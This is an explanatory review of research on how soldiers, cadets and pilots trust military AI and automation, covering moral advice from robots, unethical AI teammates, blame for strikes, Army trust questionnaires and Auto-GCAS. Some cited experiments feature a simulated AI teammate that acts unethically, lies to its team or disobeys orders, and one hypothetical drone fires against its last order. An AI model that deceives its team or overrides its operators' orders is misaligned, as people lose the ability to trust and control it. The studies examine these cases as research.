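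The comparison between the robot and human advisers is also imprecise, because the groups had only 41 and 21 cadets. The true difference in the share of cadets each adviser swayed could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. The study found no sign that cadets discount moral advice from a robot, but it can't show that they give it as much weight as a human's.

### What the cadets said about the robot

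The cadets' written reasons changed along with their choices. Among those with the robot, the share who mentioned keeping the total number of deaths down fell from 49% after the first message to 22% after the second, while the share who mentioned protecting civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Several cadets wrote that soldiers had "signed up to fight" and civilians had not. One settled for the "next best option" because killing only civilians "would make me a monster".

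Many cadets doubted that the robot had any standing to give moral advice. "He is a computer program and does not know moral correctness", one wrote. Another found it "useful for intel, but I do not particularly trust it for advice". Among the cadets with the human adviser, one wrote "He's an idiot", but none questioned whether the adviser could reason morally.

As a group, the cadets relied on the robot's moral advice about as much as on the human's but expressed much less faith in its morals. Tossell and colleagues separate two kinds of trust that might be involved: moral trust, in which a person endorses the values they attribute to the adviser, and epistemic trust, in which a person defers to the adviser's better information or reasoning. Neither seems to describe most of these cadets well. Statements of plain deference never exceeded 8% of responses, and the messages contained no new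 facts to defer to, since the cadets already had the death tolls.

A more modest explanation is that each message drew the cadets' attention to a different number. If so, a machine's moral advice works more as a reminder than as an authority. This is not very reassuring, because the cadets got a second message a few minutes later, but an officer deciding on a strike may get only one recommendation, just before the decision, with no later message to counter it. Tossell and colleagues sensibly advise designers to show competing values at the same time.

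These cadets had also received ethics training, and they faced a single imaginary trade-off. Advice from an AI seems to affect people's moral decisions in other settings too, as Wolff (2026) found in a dissertation of four studies.

### A teammate that does wrong itself

Tossell's robot only made recommendations, whereas the AI teammate in *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) acted. Two humans and an AI, secretly played by a confederate, worked as a team through three simulated missions. In each mission, the AI did something ethical or unethical. Afterward, the researchers measured the participants' trust in the AI and in their human partner, using measures such as confidence, fear and how closely they monitored the teammate.

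Unethical acts lowered trust in the AI on nearly all measures. They had little effect on trust in the human partner, although they changed how much fear and suspicion people felt towards that partner. By the third mission, trust in the AI had returned to its level from the first.

Trust returned to its first measured level, but the experiment can't show that it fully recovered. The first measurement came after the first mission, when an unethical AI had already misbehaved once, so trust may already have been low.

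Participants' trust also had no significant relation to how well they performed individually. In a related experiment, reported in *Towards Ethical AI*, Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran 40 teams, each with two participants and an autonomous teammate, through three missions. Again the teammate acted ethically or unethically in each mission, but this time it then apologised or denied having done wrong. Teams with an unethical teammate had less trust in it and in the team as a whole, but they scored no worse and finished faster.

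This is some of the best evidence that people judge an AI teammate by more than performance. The team scored as well with the unethical teammate as with the ethical one and took less time, so someone who cared only about results should have trusted it at least as much. Participants may have taken the unethical act as a sign that the teammate would perform poorly later, although three missions gave them a fair amount of evidence against this.

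Both experiments studied human-AI teams in general, not soldiers, whose training may make them more or less tolerant of a machine that breaks rules to save time. Participants also had to work with the teammate they rated. They weren't offered a slower but ethical replacement, so the experiments don't show whether people would give up speed to get one.

### Apologies, explanations and signs of improvement

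Neither the apology nor the denial effectively restored trust in the 2024 experiment. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 experiment, in which trust returned to first-mission levels. Trust may rise as people get used to a teammate but remain below what a well-behaved teammate would have earned.

*Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming* reports on focus groups with people who had worked with a simulated teammate that broke ethical rules and then apologised or denied it. Again, neither apologies nor denials restored trust. Participants trusted the teammate less but still felt they could trust it to carry out tasks. In a separate study with written scenarios, people thought some kinds of violation more unethical than others, but the kind of violation made no difference to how much trust they lost.

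An explanation may do better than an apology, depending on the offence. In an online experiment, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) found that explanations raised people's trust when an AI had disobeyed orders but lowered it when the AI had lied. This may be because an explanation helps only when it gives a reason the listener can accept. A teammate may have a good reason for disobeying an order, and the US Army's mission command allows subordinates some initiative. It is harder to imagine a good reason for lying to one's own team, and explaining the lie confirms that it was deliberate.

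Lopez, Textor and colleagues (2023), in *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human–AI teaming*, interviewed 14 US Air Force pilots, who might fly with such a teammate. As for repairing trust, the pilots wanted to understand how the machine had reached its decision. They also expected it to show that it was improving, or at least that it planned to. An apology alone does neither, which may be why apologies did so badly in the laboratory. But the pilots worried that they wouldn't be able to follow a machine's processing even if someone showed it to them.

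### Pilots as parents

The pilots in these interviews tended to see themselves as parents raising a machine that was still developing. While it was immature, they would feel responsible for what it did, and they might not lose any trust in it if it acted unethically. Once they felt it had matured, the same act would probably reduce their trust.

So the pilots had trouble assigning moral responsibility to the machine at either stage. They saw a young machine much like a small child, as unable to bear moral responsibility. A mature machine might be able to, but by then its decisions could be too complex for a human to follow, and it is hard to hold a machine accountable for decisions one can't understand. Lopez and colleagues call this a "duality" in how the pilots saw their future teammates.

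The parental view resembles Wood's idea of a handler, since in both, a human answers for an opaque partner. But a parent expects to stop answering for the child, while a handler answers for the dog throughout its working life. The handler idea fits official US policy better on this point, because the Defense Department's principles keep humans responsible for AI systems however capable they become.

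The comparison with a child also raises a practical problem, because nobody has said when a machine should count as an adult. Two pilots in the same squadron could disagree, with one forgiving an act that would lead the other to ground the aircraft. These views also came from 14 people, most of whom could only imagine such a teammate, so they are better evidence of how pilots reason about trust than of what pilots would do after a machine wrongly killed someone.

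### Who gets the blame for a strike

Losing trust in a machine affects whether people will depend on it again, while blame concerns what it has already done and can come from people who have never worked with it. *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2019) reports three surveys about a military dilemma. Launching a missile strike on a terrorist compound might kill a child, and cancelling it might allow a terrorist attack. Depending on the version respondents read, the decision belonged to a human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI agent.

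Seventy-two per cent of respondents were comfortable judging the AI morally. Those who did judge the machines held them to the same standard as the human, and more than 80% thought the agent should launch. In a review of this research, Malle and Scheutz (2021) likewise conclude that people apply the same norms to human and artificial agents when asked how the agents should decide.

People, however, blamed the human pilot more for cancelling the strike than for launching it, while their blame of the machines showed no such clear pattern. The researchers think the chain of command explains the difference. In their view, respondents see a human pilot as part of a military structure, so superiors' approval of the strike helps excuse a pilot who launches it, while a pilot who cancels has gone against those superiors. Respondents less readily see a machine as part of that structure, so the same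 approval does less to excuse it.

If this is right, the chain of command protects a person who carries out an approved strike and puts pressure on one who shows restraint. A machine that launches a strike would get less of that protection in the public's eyes, even with the same approval. These surveys were of ordinary people, and soldiers might see this differently because they know the chain of command from the inside and are used to equipment that does what its operator's superiors have authorised.

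Differences in blame between humans and machines can also be fragile. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle tested this online with 199 people, using a scenario outside the military. In the scenario, a repairman or a repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train with four miners aboard. Diverting the train would save the four but kill one miner on a side track.

In an earlier version of the story, 49% of people thought it wrong for the human to divert the train, compared with 13% for the robot. When the agent let the train run on, 15% thought that wrong for the human, compared with 30% for the robot. So people seemed to want the robot to step in and the human to hold back. Scheutz and Malle then rewrote the story to make clear that hitting the single miner was what would slow the train, and the gap between human and robot disappeared. For both agents, about 36%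 thought it wrong to divert the train and 16% thought it wrong to do nothing.

Scheutz and Malle point out that the new wording also put more stress on saving lives, so they can't tell which change mattered. Question order also had an effect. Only 14% thought it wrong for the human to do nothing when they judged the human first, compared with 35% when they had just judged a robot that did nothing. Perhaps people find a human's inaction less acceptable once they associate it with a machine. A single survey showing that people blame machines more, or less, than humans is weak grounds for military policy.

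### Feeling less responsible

Human operators also judge their own part in a decision. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025), military cadets played drone operators who decided whether to attack, given the presence of enemies and the risk of harming others. Only some trials posed a moral conflict. The cadets did the task without AI support, with an AI that leaned towards attacking, and with one that leaned towards caution.

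In the morally difficult trials, the AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions, much as SIEMA's messages did. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. So the effect doesn't seem to depend on aggressive advice, and a cautious adviser may also produce it.

On a second, indirect measure, by contrast, the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling of being the cause of an event, was higher in the morally difficult trials. Psychologists typically measure this feeling indirectly by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its result, which tends to seem shorter when people feel they caused the result. This doesn't strictly contradict the first finding, which concerns the presence of an AI rather than the type of decision. But the two findings suggest that what operators say about their responsibility doesn't fully reflect how involved they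 feel.

The drop in reported responsibility also complicates the explanation that people in the pasteurisation experiment that Lee and See reviewed may have felt able to share responsibility with a human partner but not with a machine. These cadets seem to have shifted some responsibility to a machine, at least compared with deciding alone.

An article from the Australian Army Research Centre describes the pessimists' argument that personnel will take less care to prevent problems if they can blame a machine for them. It also raises the longer-term risk of "moral deskilling", in which people who rely on a machine for ethical decisions gradually lose the ability to make them alone. Salatino and colleagues' result is consistent with the first worry, but people who feel less responsible do not necessarily take less care. An experiment on deskilling would have to follow people for much longer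 than one session.

### Incompetence and wrongdoing

There are some signs that people respond differently to an incompetent teammate than to an unethical one, which may do its job very well but by means it shouldn't use. Schelble and colleagues note that their 2023 results differ from those of earlier experiments with incompetent machines, in which trust was related to individual performance. The focus groups still trusted an unethical teammate with tasks, and one of Tossell's cadets valued the robot's intelligence while rejecting its advice. This fits Wood's distinction between performance trust and moral trust, and suggests that a machine can lose one kind of trust while keeping much of the other.

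The evidence doesn't yet show that the two losses of trust work differently, though. A machine's mistakes usually lower the team's results directly, whereas the unethical teammate in the 2024 experiment left the score unchanged. Trust may have been unrelated to performance only because the unethical act didn't harm the task. A fair test would have an AI do the same harm in both conditions, such as striking a building with civilians inside. Researchers would tell half the participants that the AI had misread its sensors and the other half that it had seen the civilians and struck anyway, then compare how far trust fell and how quickly it returned.

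Researchers would also need to run the test with soldiers. Tossell and Salatino studied cadets, but they measured how an AI influenced decisions and feelings of responsibility, not how trust changed after an AI did wrong. Lopez and colleagues asked pilots about that directly, but only in interviews. The experiments that measured the fall in trust were not designed around military personnel.

Soldiers may also disagree about which kind of failure they have seen. The Army value of Integrity applies to someone who could have acted otherwise, and the pilots weren't sure that a machine could. A pilot who thinks of the machine as a child would probably attribute the strike on the building to poor training and send the machine back for more, while one who thinks of it as an adult might never fly with it again.

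## What soldiers ask of AI-enabled weapons

Researchers can also ask soldiers what they want from an armed machine, ideally just after they have used one. In 2023 and 2024, a US Army laboratory did this with drones that drop munitions and four-legged robots that carry guns. The work was part of a wider Pentagon effort to find out whether people trust AI systems as much as they should.

### A centre for measuring calibrated trust

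The Pentagon's research and engineering office and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) in 2023. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. CaTE set out to develop these standards and to help the armed services check that a system is safe and reliable before they issue it. In April 2025 it published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons, which covers both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust in it, according to the research notes *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026).

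The Army's Armaments Center at Picatinny Arsenal, New Jersey, took on the weapons part of the work. Its Tactical Behavior Research Laboratory had to develop ways of measuring soldiers' trust in lethal AI-enabled systems. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, explain that the existing questionnaires were too general for this. Their developers had tested them mostly on civilians, or on young military personnel with little operational experience, and the questions did not cover what a weapon might do to the people beside it.

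### Six events and 114 soldiers

The laboratory collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events.

| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table-top exercise | 13 | Fought two battles on paper under a retired general, without robots and then with those expected by 2030 and 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstration | 10 | Assembled drones, watched live fire and heard why some systems failed | After each of four demonstrations |
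| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and four-legged robot | After the simulation |
| Force-on-force exercise | 18 | Ran platoon and company missions over three weeks with simulated munitions | Before and after training, then after each level of mission |
| Engineering event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI mission-planning software in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
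| Live fire | 24 | Trained to drop practice rounds from drones (18) or shoot with the robot (6) | Before and after training, then after using the weapon |

The live-fire event ended when all three drones were broken. The robot also malfunctioned, and only four of its six soldiers managed to zero the weapon and finish a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues reasonably call the broken drones an important data point on trust, but the breakages also reflect how reliable the drones were.

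The laboratory wrote the questionnaire after consulting a major and a sergeant first class at West Point, whom it met through a cadet intern. Soldiers had to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy", the comrade a soldier is paired with, for jobs where a mistake could get someone killed. These included staying concealed, giving covering fire, watching a flank, avoiding friendly fire and carrying out an order to kill without constant supervision. Some questions used a scale from 1 to 5, and others were true-or-false or short-answer.

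The researchers then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. They used data from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercise and the engineering event, which 67 soldiers attended in total. The analysis found four groups. The first covered whether the device follows the mission plan and functions properly, the second whether it is negligent or dangerous, and the third how it compares with a soldier. The fourth was odd because it consisted of positive questions about trust with negative weights. Mezzacappa and colleagues concluded that this version of the questionnaire may not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing or asked two things at once.

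The researchers published no trust scores, so there are no figures for how far trust rose after training or fell after a breakdown. The soldiers' answers grouped questions about following a plan with questions about functioning, although the first is usually expected of a subordinate and the second of equipment. Questions comparing the device with a soldier formed a separate group. Perhaps soldiers regard obedience as part of a weapon working properly, and don't need the weapon to be as good as a comrade. But 67 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis, and the questions had known faults.

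### What the soldiers wanted

The same laboratory also ran four questionnaires about what soldiers want from such weapons. *Soldier Perspectives in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) summarises the answers. The largest had 140 respondents and the smallest had 10. Most respondents were American, and some answered online instead of at an exercise.

The soldiers' views on lethal use ranged from never employing an autonomous weapon to letting the AI identify, target and engage on its own. They were generally more comfortable with AI that finds and watches targets than with AI that kills. They expected the machines to make units more lethal and more likely to survive, but did not see the machines as battle buddies, teammates or substitutes for human fighters. This is a problem for a trust questionnaire built on comparing AI with a battle buddy.

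Many of the soldiers' worries, such as battery life, weather, weight, network connections and breakdowns, would apply to any equipment. They also doubted that the machines could adapt to the unexpected, and some thought a soldier would have to stay close by and watch them carefully. *Human Systems Integration for Human Machine Integrated Formations* (Mezzacappa, 2025), a set of slides for a March 2025 conference, quotes one soldier's request, "Make sure the thing doesn't kill me". Another soldier wrote that the more designers consider the user, "the better the chances are that Soldiers will like the weapon system". Soldiers most often asked for something simple and reliable that does not slow the unit down. They also wanted a kill switch and a display of the system's status, and preferred joysticks to voice commands, which they thought would fail in the chaos of battle.

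In written answers, soldiers asked for at least 90% accuracy in telling friend from foe, and some wanted 100% for friendly forces and civilians, with no chance of friendly fire. In the two smaller questionnaires, of 22 and 10 soldiers, respondents stated what confidence level an AI would have to report before they acted on its output. They wanted at least 60%, and the average was between 70 and 80%.

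These answers are hard to reconcile. If a system's reported confidence is accurate, one in five of the identifications it makes at 80% confidence will be wrong, so a soldier who fires on them cannot also expect no friendly fire. The questions covered several stages of an attack, though, and 80% may be enough for deciding to take a closer look. If the reported confidence is inaccurate, the threshold means very little, because a system that always reports 95% would pass it however often it was wrong.

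Mezzacappa and colleagues also found that soldiers wanted evidence. Those who would make command decisions asked above all to use the weapon themselves in many difficult conditions. If they couldn't, they most valued the word of soldiers who had done so. Mezzacappa and colleagues add that commanders should see test results from disinterested third parties.

### What twelve experts wanted

*Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey that gives more weight to how a machine should behave in a team. The survey had a different purpose, which was to help design a simulator for research on teams that direct forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Twelve of the 13 people invited completed it. All had military backgrounds and experience of command and control, and all worked for Sonalysts, the company that was building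 the simulator.

The experts rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are their average ratings for some of the things an autonomous teammate in the simulator must be able to do:

| Ability | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Tell teammates about progress and changes | 4.67 |
| Accept guidance as conditions and priorities change | 4.50 |
| Adhere to a chain of command | 4.25 |
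| Warn teammates when it is likely to fail | 4.25 |
| Monitor and report its own status accurately | 4.25 |
| Respond proactively as the situation evolves | 4.00 |
| Repair trust after errors | 3.92 |

They mostly rejected the idea that humans and machines should have interchangeable roles, which averaged 2.50.

The differences near the top of the table are too small to matter. If one expert had rated accepting guidance 2 instead of 5, its average would have fallen to 4.25, level with the chain of command. The experts also rated what a research simulator needs, not how much each ability would increase their trust. A simulator may need an ability because researchers want to study it.

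The better evidence on trust itself comes from an open question that asked the experts what would lead them to trust or distrust an autonomous teammate. Three wanted to understand its decision logic, two mentioned a good record and two wanted it to signal when it could not handle a problem. Erratic behaviour, surprises, bad data and acting without a human would damage trust. One expert would distrust a system that recommended something the team had never thought of, particularly if it gave no reasons. A staff that rejects every new idea gets little from an AI adviser, though the distrust is understandable. Another expert wanted the machine's behaviour to be both conventional and novel, as long as it was correct.

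Hardly any of this came from experience. When asked which autonomous systems they used, five experts said none. Others named car safety features and Google Maps, and one answered, "Siri on my iPhone... I think that's it." The soldiers at the Army's events had handled the weapons, and they were sceptical of voice commands, whereas McCarthy and colleagues list normal speech among the features that experts wanted in a machine teammate.

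### Equipment or subordinate

The soldiers' and experts' requests fall roughly into three categories: technical performance, communication and the conduct expected of a subordinate. Ruggedness and battery life are purely technical, but most of the other requests involve all three.

| Request | Technical performance | Communication | Conduct of a subordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on command (soldiers) | The stop works at long range and under jamming | The operator can see that the weapon has stopped | It stops at once, even with a target in view |
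| Tell friend from foe (soldiers) | It identifies people and vehicles accurately | It shows how it reached its answer | It holds fire when unsure |
| Accept new guidance (experts) | It can replan during a mission | It acknowledges the change | It drops the old task for the new one |
| Adhere to a chain of command (experts) | It can verify who is giving an order | It reports to the right person | It ignores people with no authority over it |
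| Warn of likely failure (experts) | It detects conditions that it handles badly | The warning comes in time to act on | It admits its limits |

Warning others that one may fail is the clearest example of the overlap. In a person, it would count as Integrity under the Army Values, but a machine can do it only if engineers have given it a way to recognise unfamiliar conditions, however good its character.

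Testers have already put much of the right-hand column into engineering terms. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts effective performance first among the qualities of a trustworthy system. It adds that the system should be safe, reliable and understandable, report problems it can't handle, and remain under human control when something goes wrong. This gives a lot of support to the sceptical view that good conduct in a machine is only another specification.

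These requests can conflict. The experts wanted a machine that accepts guidance and responds proactively. Suppose an operator orders an armed drone to watch a crossroads and hold fire, then loses contact with it as enemy vehicles turn towards the platoon. A strictly obedient drone would hold fire, while a proactive one might fire against its last order. Army doctrine expects a human subordinate to decide by considering what the commander was trying to achieve. Neither group said much about how a machine should do this, but the soldiers' demand for control throughout an attack suggests that most would prefer the obedient drone.

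### Whether trust scores predict use

The laboratory's virtual environment recorded both how far soldiers relied on the simulated weapons and their answers about trust. This design is right for testing whether one predicts the other, but Mezzacappa and colleagues have not reported the comparison. The closest evidence comes from a 2020 Army trial at Fort Carson, Colorado. *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles* (Brewer, Baker and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of a platoon that controlled armed robotic vehicles from inside other armoured vehicles.

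The crews gave the robotic vehicles low ratings. On a scale from 1 to 7, operators rated the vehicles' trustworthiness at 1.57 on average, and gunners rated it at 3.50. Operators rated the vehicles' autonomous capabilities at 1.43, and gunners rated them at 2.00. Soldiers did many tasks by hand, despite substantial training on the automated functions. In live gunnery, however, three of the four crews scored between 600 and 685 points out of a possible 700 over seven engagements. The fourth, a crew of novices, scored 299.

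Low trust went with low use here, as one would expect if questionnaires predict behaviour. But the vehicles had technical faults, and safety restrictions limited their speed in autonomous mode. A crew in a hurry would have driven manually even if it trusted the software completely. Low use may also cause low trust, since soldiers who rarely use a function have little chance to learn that it works. The gunners rated the robots' self-driving poorly without ever having used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspect that they had picked up the operators' opinion.

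Brewer and colleagues warn that soldiers leave technology "in the box" if they think it unreliable or unsafe. At Fort Carson, soldiers used the robots but left much of their autonomy unused. An official who saw only the gunnery scores might have concluded that the autonomy was a success. A trust questionnaire can show that something is wrong, but it takes interviews and records of use to find out whether the problem is the software, the speed limit or the crew's habits. A 2002 study of automated aids, cited by Lee and See, also found that a favourable opinion of an aid does not guarantee its use.

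### A trust score as an acceptance test

An army could require a weapon to reach a minimum trust score before it enters service. This would at least stop officials from issuing weapons that soldiers are sure not to use. But it would also favor weapons that soldiers trust highly, which is only good if those weapons work well enough to justify that trust.

The Patriot air-defence system shows the danger. In the 2003 Iraq war it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged, but it also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024), the operators had the time and the means to see that the aircraft were not missiles and stop the engagements. Their training had taught them to trust the system instead of questioning it. Patriot would probably have scored very well on a trust questionnaire just before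 the war. The Fort Carson robots would have scored badly, even though their crews were sensible to be cautious about faulty prototypes.

An average trust rating can also hide what matters most, which is whether soldiers know when a system is unreliable. Suppose a drone needs an average rating of 4 out of 5 to pass, and it identifies vehicles correctly 98% of the time by day but only 70% at dusk. One platoon hasn't noticed the difference and rates its trust at 4.2 in both conditions, so the drone passes. Another has noticed and rates its trust at 4.6 by day and 2.4 at dusk, so the drone fails with an average of 3.5. The second platoon is much safer to send out with the drone, because it knows to rely on it less at dusk.

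It's also unclear whose trust should count. At Fort Carson, gunners on average rated the vehicles more than twice as trustworthy as the operators did. Trust also varies with a person's education, experience and personality, according to the Pentagon's guidebook. The same weapon, running the same software, could therefore pass a test of trust in one battalion and fail it in another.

A pass mark would also encourage manufacturers to raise the score as cheaply as possible. Razin and Alexander note that vendors generally want to maximise trust, and cite research in which merely appearing transparent increased it. A contractor could add a screen of plausible explanations without changing the targeting software. The guidebook warns against fixed technical limits in policy by citing Goodhart's law, the idea that a measurement stops being informative once people aim for a particular result, but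 the law applies at least as well to a trust score.

The Department of Defense guidebook advises testers evaluating a human-machine team to go beyond questionnaires and measure whether people understand the situation, know who is in control and get information in time, and how well the team carries out the commander's intent. It acknowledges that the department's measures are not yet comprehensive or mature. Razin and Alexander want testers to assess trust and trustworthiness together, repeatedly, and with the people who will use the system. In the drone example, testers would check whether soldiers rely on the drone less at dusk, when it makes more mistakes. A low trust rating for those conditions would suggest that the training had worked.

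## Fighter pilots, ground controllers and uncrewed aircraft

Soldiers at the Army's events wanted a switch that would stop a machine at once, whereas F-16 pilots have had to get used to a machine that takes the controls away from them. That machine, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), does only one thing, so it is much simpler than the AI agents that the US Air Force now wants to fly beside its fighters. But Air Force pilots have flown with it since 2014, and a mistake by the system could kill them.

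### Taking control from the pilot

Collision with the ground is the leading cause of lost F-16s and lost F-16 pilots, according to *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model*, a study of how pilots received Auto-GCAS. In the crashes this system is meant to prevent, the aircraft is working, but the pilot has lost track of which way is up or has passed out from the force of a hard turn. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that earlier systems only gave warnings, which were often false alarms and didn't help an unconscious pilot. When Auto-GCAS detects an imminent collision, it takes control, levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, then returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear.

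The hard part is deciding when the system should act. Fighter pilots sometimes dive at the ground on purpose, and a system that intervened too early would ruin an attack. So the developers had pilots fly towards terrain in various conditions and pull up when they reached their limit of comfort. The pilots also rated their anxiety at that moment, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The developers measured this limit in seconds before impact. Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, but time is the better measure because a height that is safe in level flight may be fatal in a steep dive.

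From these flights they worked out what they call a nuisance budget, which starts when pilots would no longer consider a recovery a nuisance and ends at the last point where the hardest possible pull-up would clear the ground. As an invented example, suppose pilots accept any recovery that starts no more than 1.5 seconds before that last point. A recovery that starts three seconds before it would annoy them, one that starts a second before it would not, and one that starts slightly after it would be too late to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

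The designers gave Auto-GCAS three rules in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions is the system's whole purpose, but ranking it last makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. Suppose one version would prevent 95 of every 100 ground collisions but irritates pilots so much that they turn it off on a third of their flights. If collisions are as likely on those flights as on others, it prevents about 63. A version that waits longer to intervene would prevent many more if pilots always left it on, even if it stopped only 85 of every 100.

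### Why pilots came to trust it

At first many pilots didn't want the system. *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from the Australian Society of Air Safety Investigators, describes "fierce resistance" to it and says it had been in development since at least 1983. The slides also report four confirmed "saves" by May 2017, when the US Air Force cleared them for release. Four is a small number to base trust on, though in each case the pilot would presumably have hit the ground without the system. In an early survey of 142 operational pilots, only about 12% had ever had the system activate, so the rest had to judge it from training, test results and what other pilots told them.

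Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base, who knew the system much better. They said they trusted it mainly because it avoided false alarms. A pilot may go a whole career without needing a rescue, so if the system often intervened by mistake, nearly every intervention a pilot saw would be a mistake. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) cites a pilot who thought one error would probably make pilots turn such a system off.

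The test pilots also mentioned the collision-avoidance system's reliability, which they had seen in testing. Its designers had aimed to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of collision that had happened in the past. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as a recovery approaches, so the pilot can see it coming. The recovery is a manoeuvre that pilots learn to fly themselves. The interviews can't show how much each factor affected their trust, and test pilots may not be typical of squadron pilots.

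None of these reasons concerns the machine's values. The engineers satisfied "do not impede" by timing pull-ups, although one could also describe it as the deference that a good subordinate shows to a commander. This is good evidence that performance can be enough to earn trust in a life-or-death system, but it is an easy case. Auto-GCAS's only goal is to keep its pilot from hitting the ground, so the pilot never has to ask whether it is serving someone else, as the reconnaissance team might with advice that suits the brigade.

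When the system works well, pilots can also come to trust it too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that pilots who believe it will always save them could fly more recklessly, or even use it as a combat tool. The arrows could make this worse by showing a pilot exactly how much room is left. The researchers don't report that any pilot did this, but drivers with anti-lock brakes behaved in much the same way.

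### The troops who call in air strikes

A joint terminal attack controller is a service member who works with ground troops at the front and directs air strikes for their commander. A bomb that misses its target may hit the controller. In 2014, the political scientists Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider began asking these controllers whether they would rather have a crewed aircraft or a drone overhead. Human pilots flew the drones, mainly Predators and Reapers, from ground stations that could be thousands of miles away.

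*Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate* (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016) describes about 500 surveys and interviews across the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps. Their later account, *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare* (2018), puts the number of controllers and observers at about 450. Respondents chose between crewed and uncrewed aircraft in scenarios that varied the risk to the aircrew, troops on the ground, the mission and civilians, and they could add a written explanation.

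Almost 90% of controllers preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was close and the risk of friendly fire was high. When both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk, 63% did. The lower figure suggests that some controllers were reluctant to ask for a crewed aircraft when its crew would be in danger. In interviews, controllers said they would take one crewed A-10, a slow aircraft built to support ground troops, over ten remotely piloted aircraft.

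The controllers' reason was that they wanted a "warm fuzzy", a feeling of confidence in the person on the other end of the radio. They wanted a pilot with "skin in the game", who flew low enough to be in danger too. One said that "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform". MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014) quotes two writers who make the same point about drone crews. They had come to appreciate the crews' work but "never once prayed that they be brave". In their view, courage requires real danger, and a drone operator faces none.

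### Performance, communication or a shared fight

The simplest explanation is that the drones were worse at the job. *Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, points out that a drone pilot sees the battlefield through a "soda straw", in sharp detail but with little of the surrounding area. Someone in a cockpit can take in the scene much faster. Controllers also admired the A-10's gun and the plane's ability to fly slowly and stay near the fight.

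Choosing one crewed A-10 over ten remotely piloted ones doesn't quite rule this out. A remotely piloted A-10 would have the same gun but perhaps still the narrow "soda-straw" view, and ten crews that each see a small part of the battle may not match one crew that sees all of it. Askonas and Howard (2018), in *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones*, also suspect that the answers reflected attachment to a much-loved aircraft. Howard had directed both crewed and uncrewed aircraft in Iraq, and he and Askonas argue that controllers judge aircraft and pilots by how well they perform the mission, "and nothing else". They add that in Iraq and Afghanistan, drones struck US troops in only one documented friendly-fire incident, while crewed aircraft did so in dozens. As they admit, crewed aircraft were far more numerous, so these counts don't show the risk per strike.

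Communication explains less of the controllers' preference for crewed aircraft than one might expect. Controllers had met the crew face to face before only 12% of their strikes with crewed aircraft and 6% of those with drones. They had talked by phone before 30% and 13%, respectively. Drone crews were harder to get to know, but controllers mostly didn't know the pilots of crewed aircraft either, and still preferred them. Controllers who had more contact than average with drone pilots were about twice as likely to prefer drones or to have no preference. Macdonald and Schneider call the difference in support for drones almost significant, but the evidence is weak, because a gap that large would turn up by chance about 11% of the time.

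That leaves the idea that a pilot overhead shares the fight. Controllers said so directly, but the aircraft they named show that a pilot's physical presence was not enough. More than 100 of them wrote in a particular aircraft without being asked. Of those write-ins, 48% were for the A-10 and 13% for the AC-130 gunship, both of which specialise in supporting troops. Only 9% were for the F-16 and 1% for the F-15, although their pilots also fly over the battlefield. Controllers seem to have wanted a pilot whose main job was to protect people on the ground, and they complained that pilots of other fighters trained for too many other missions.

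This dedication is partly skill, because a pilot who only supports ground troops gets more practice at it. It is also partly loyalty, which a remote crew could have as well. Danger is harder to interpret, because a controller may believe that a frightened pilot concentrates better, which is a belief about performance, or may feel that someone who shares the risk has earned more trust. The survey can't separate these two reasons. A better test would ask controllers to choose between a cockpit crew and a remote crew with the same view, weapons, training and record of hits and misses. Controllers who still insisted on the cockpit crew would be basing their choice on more than performance.

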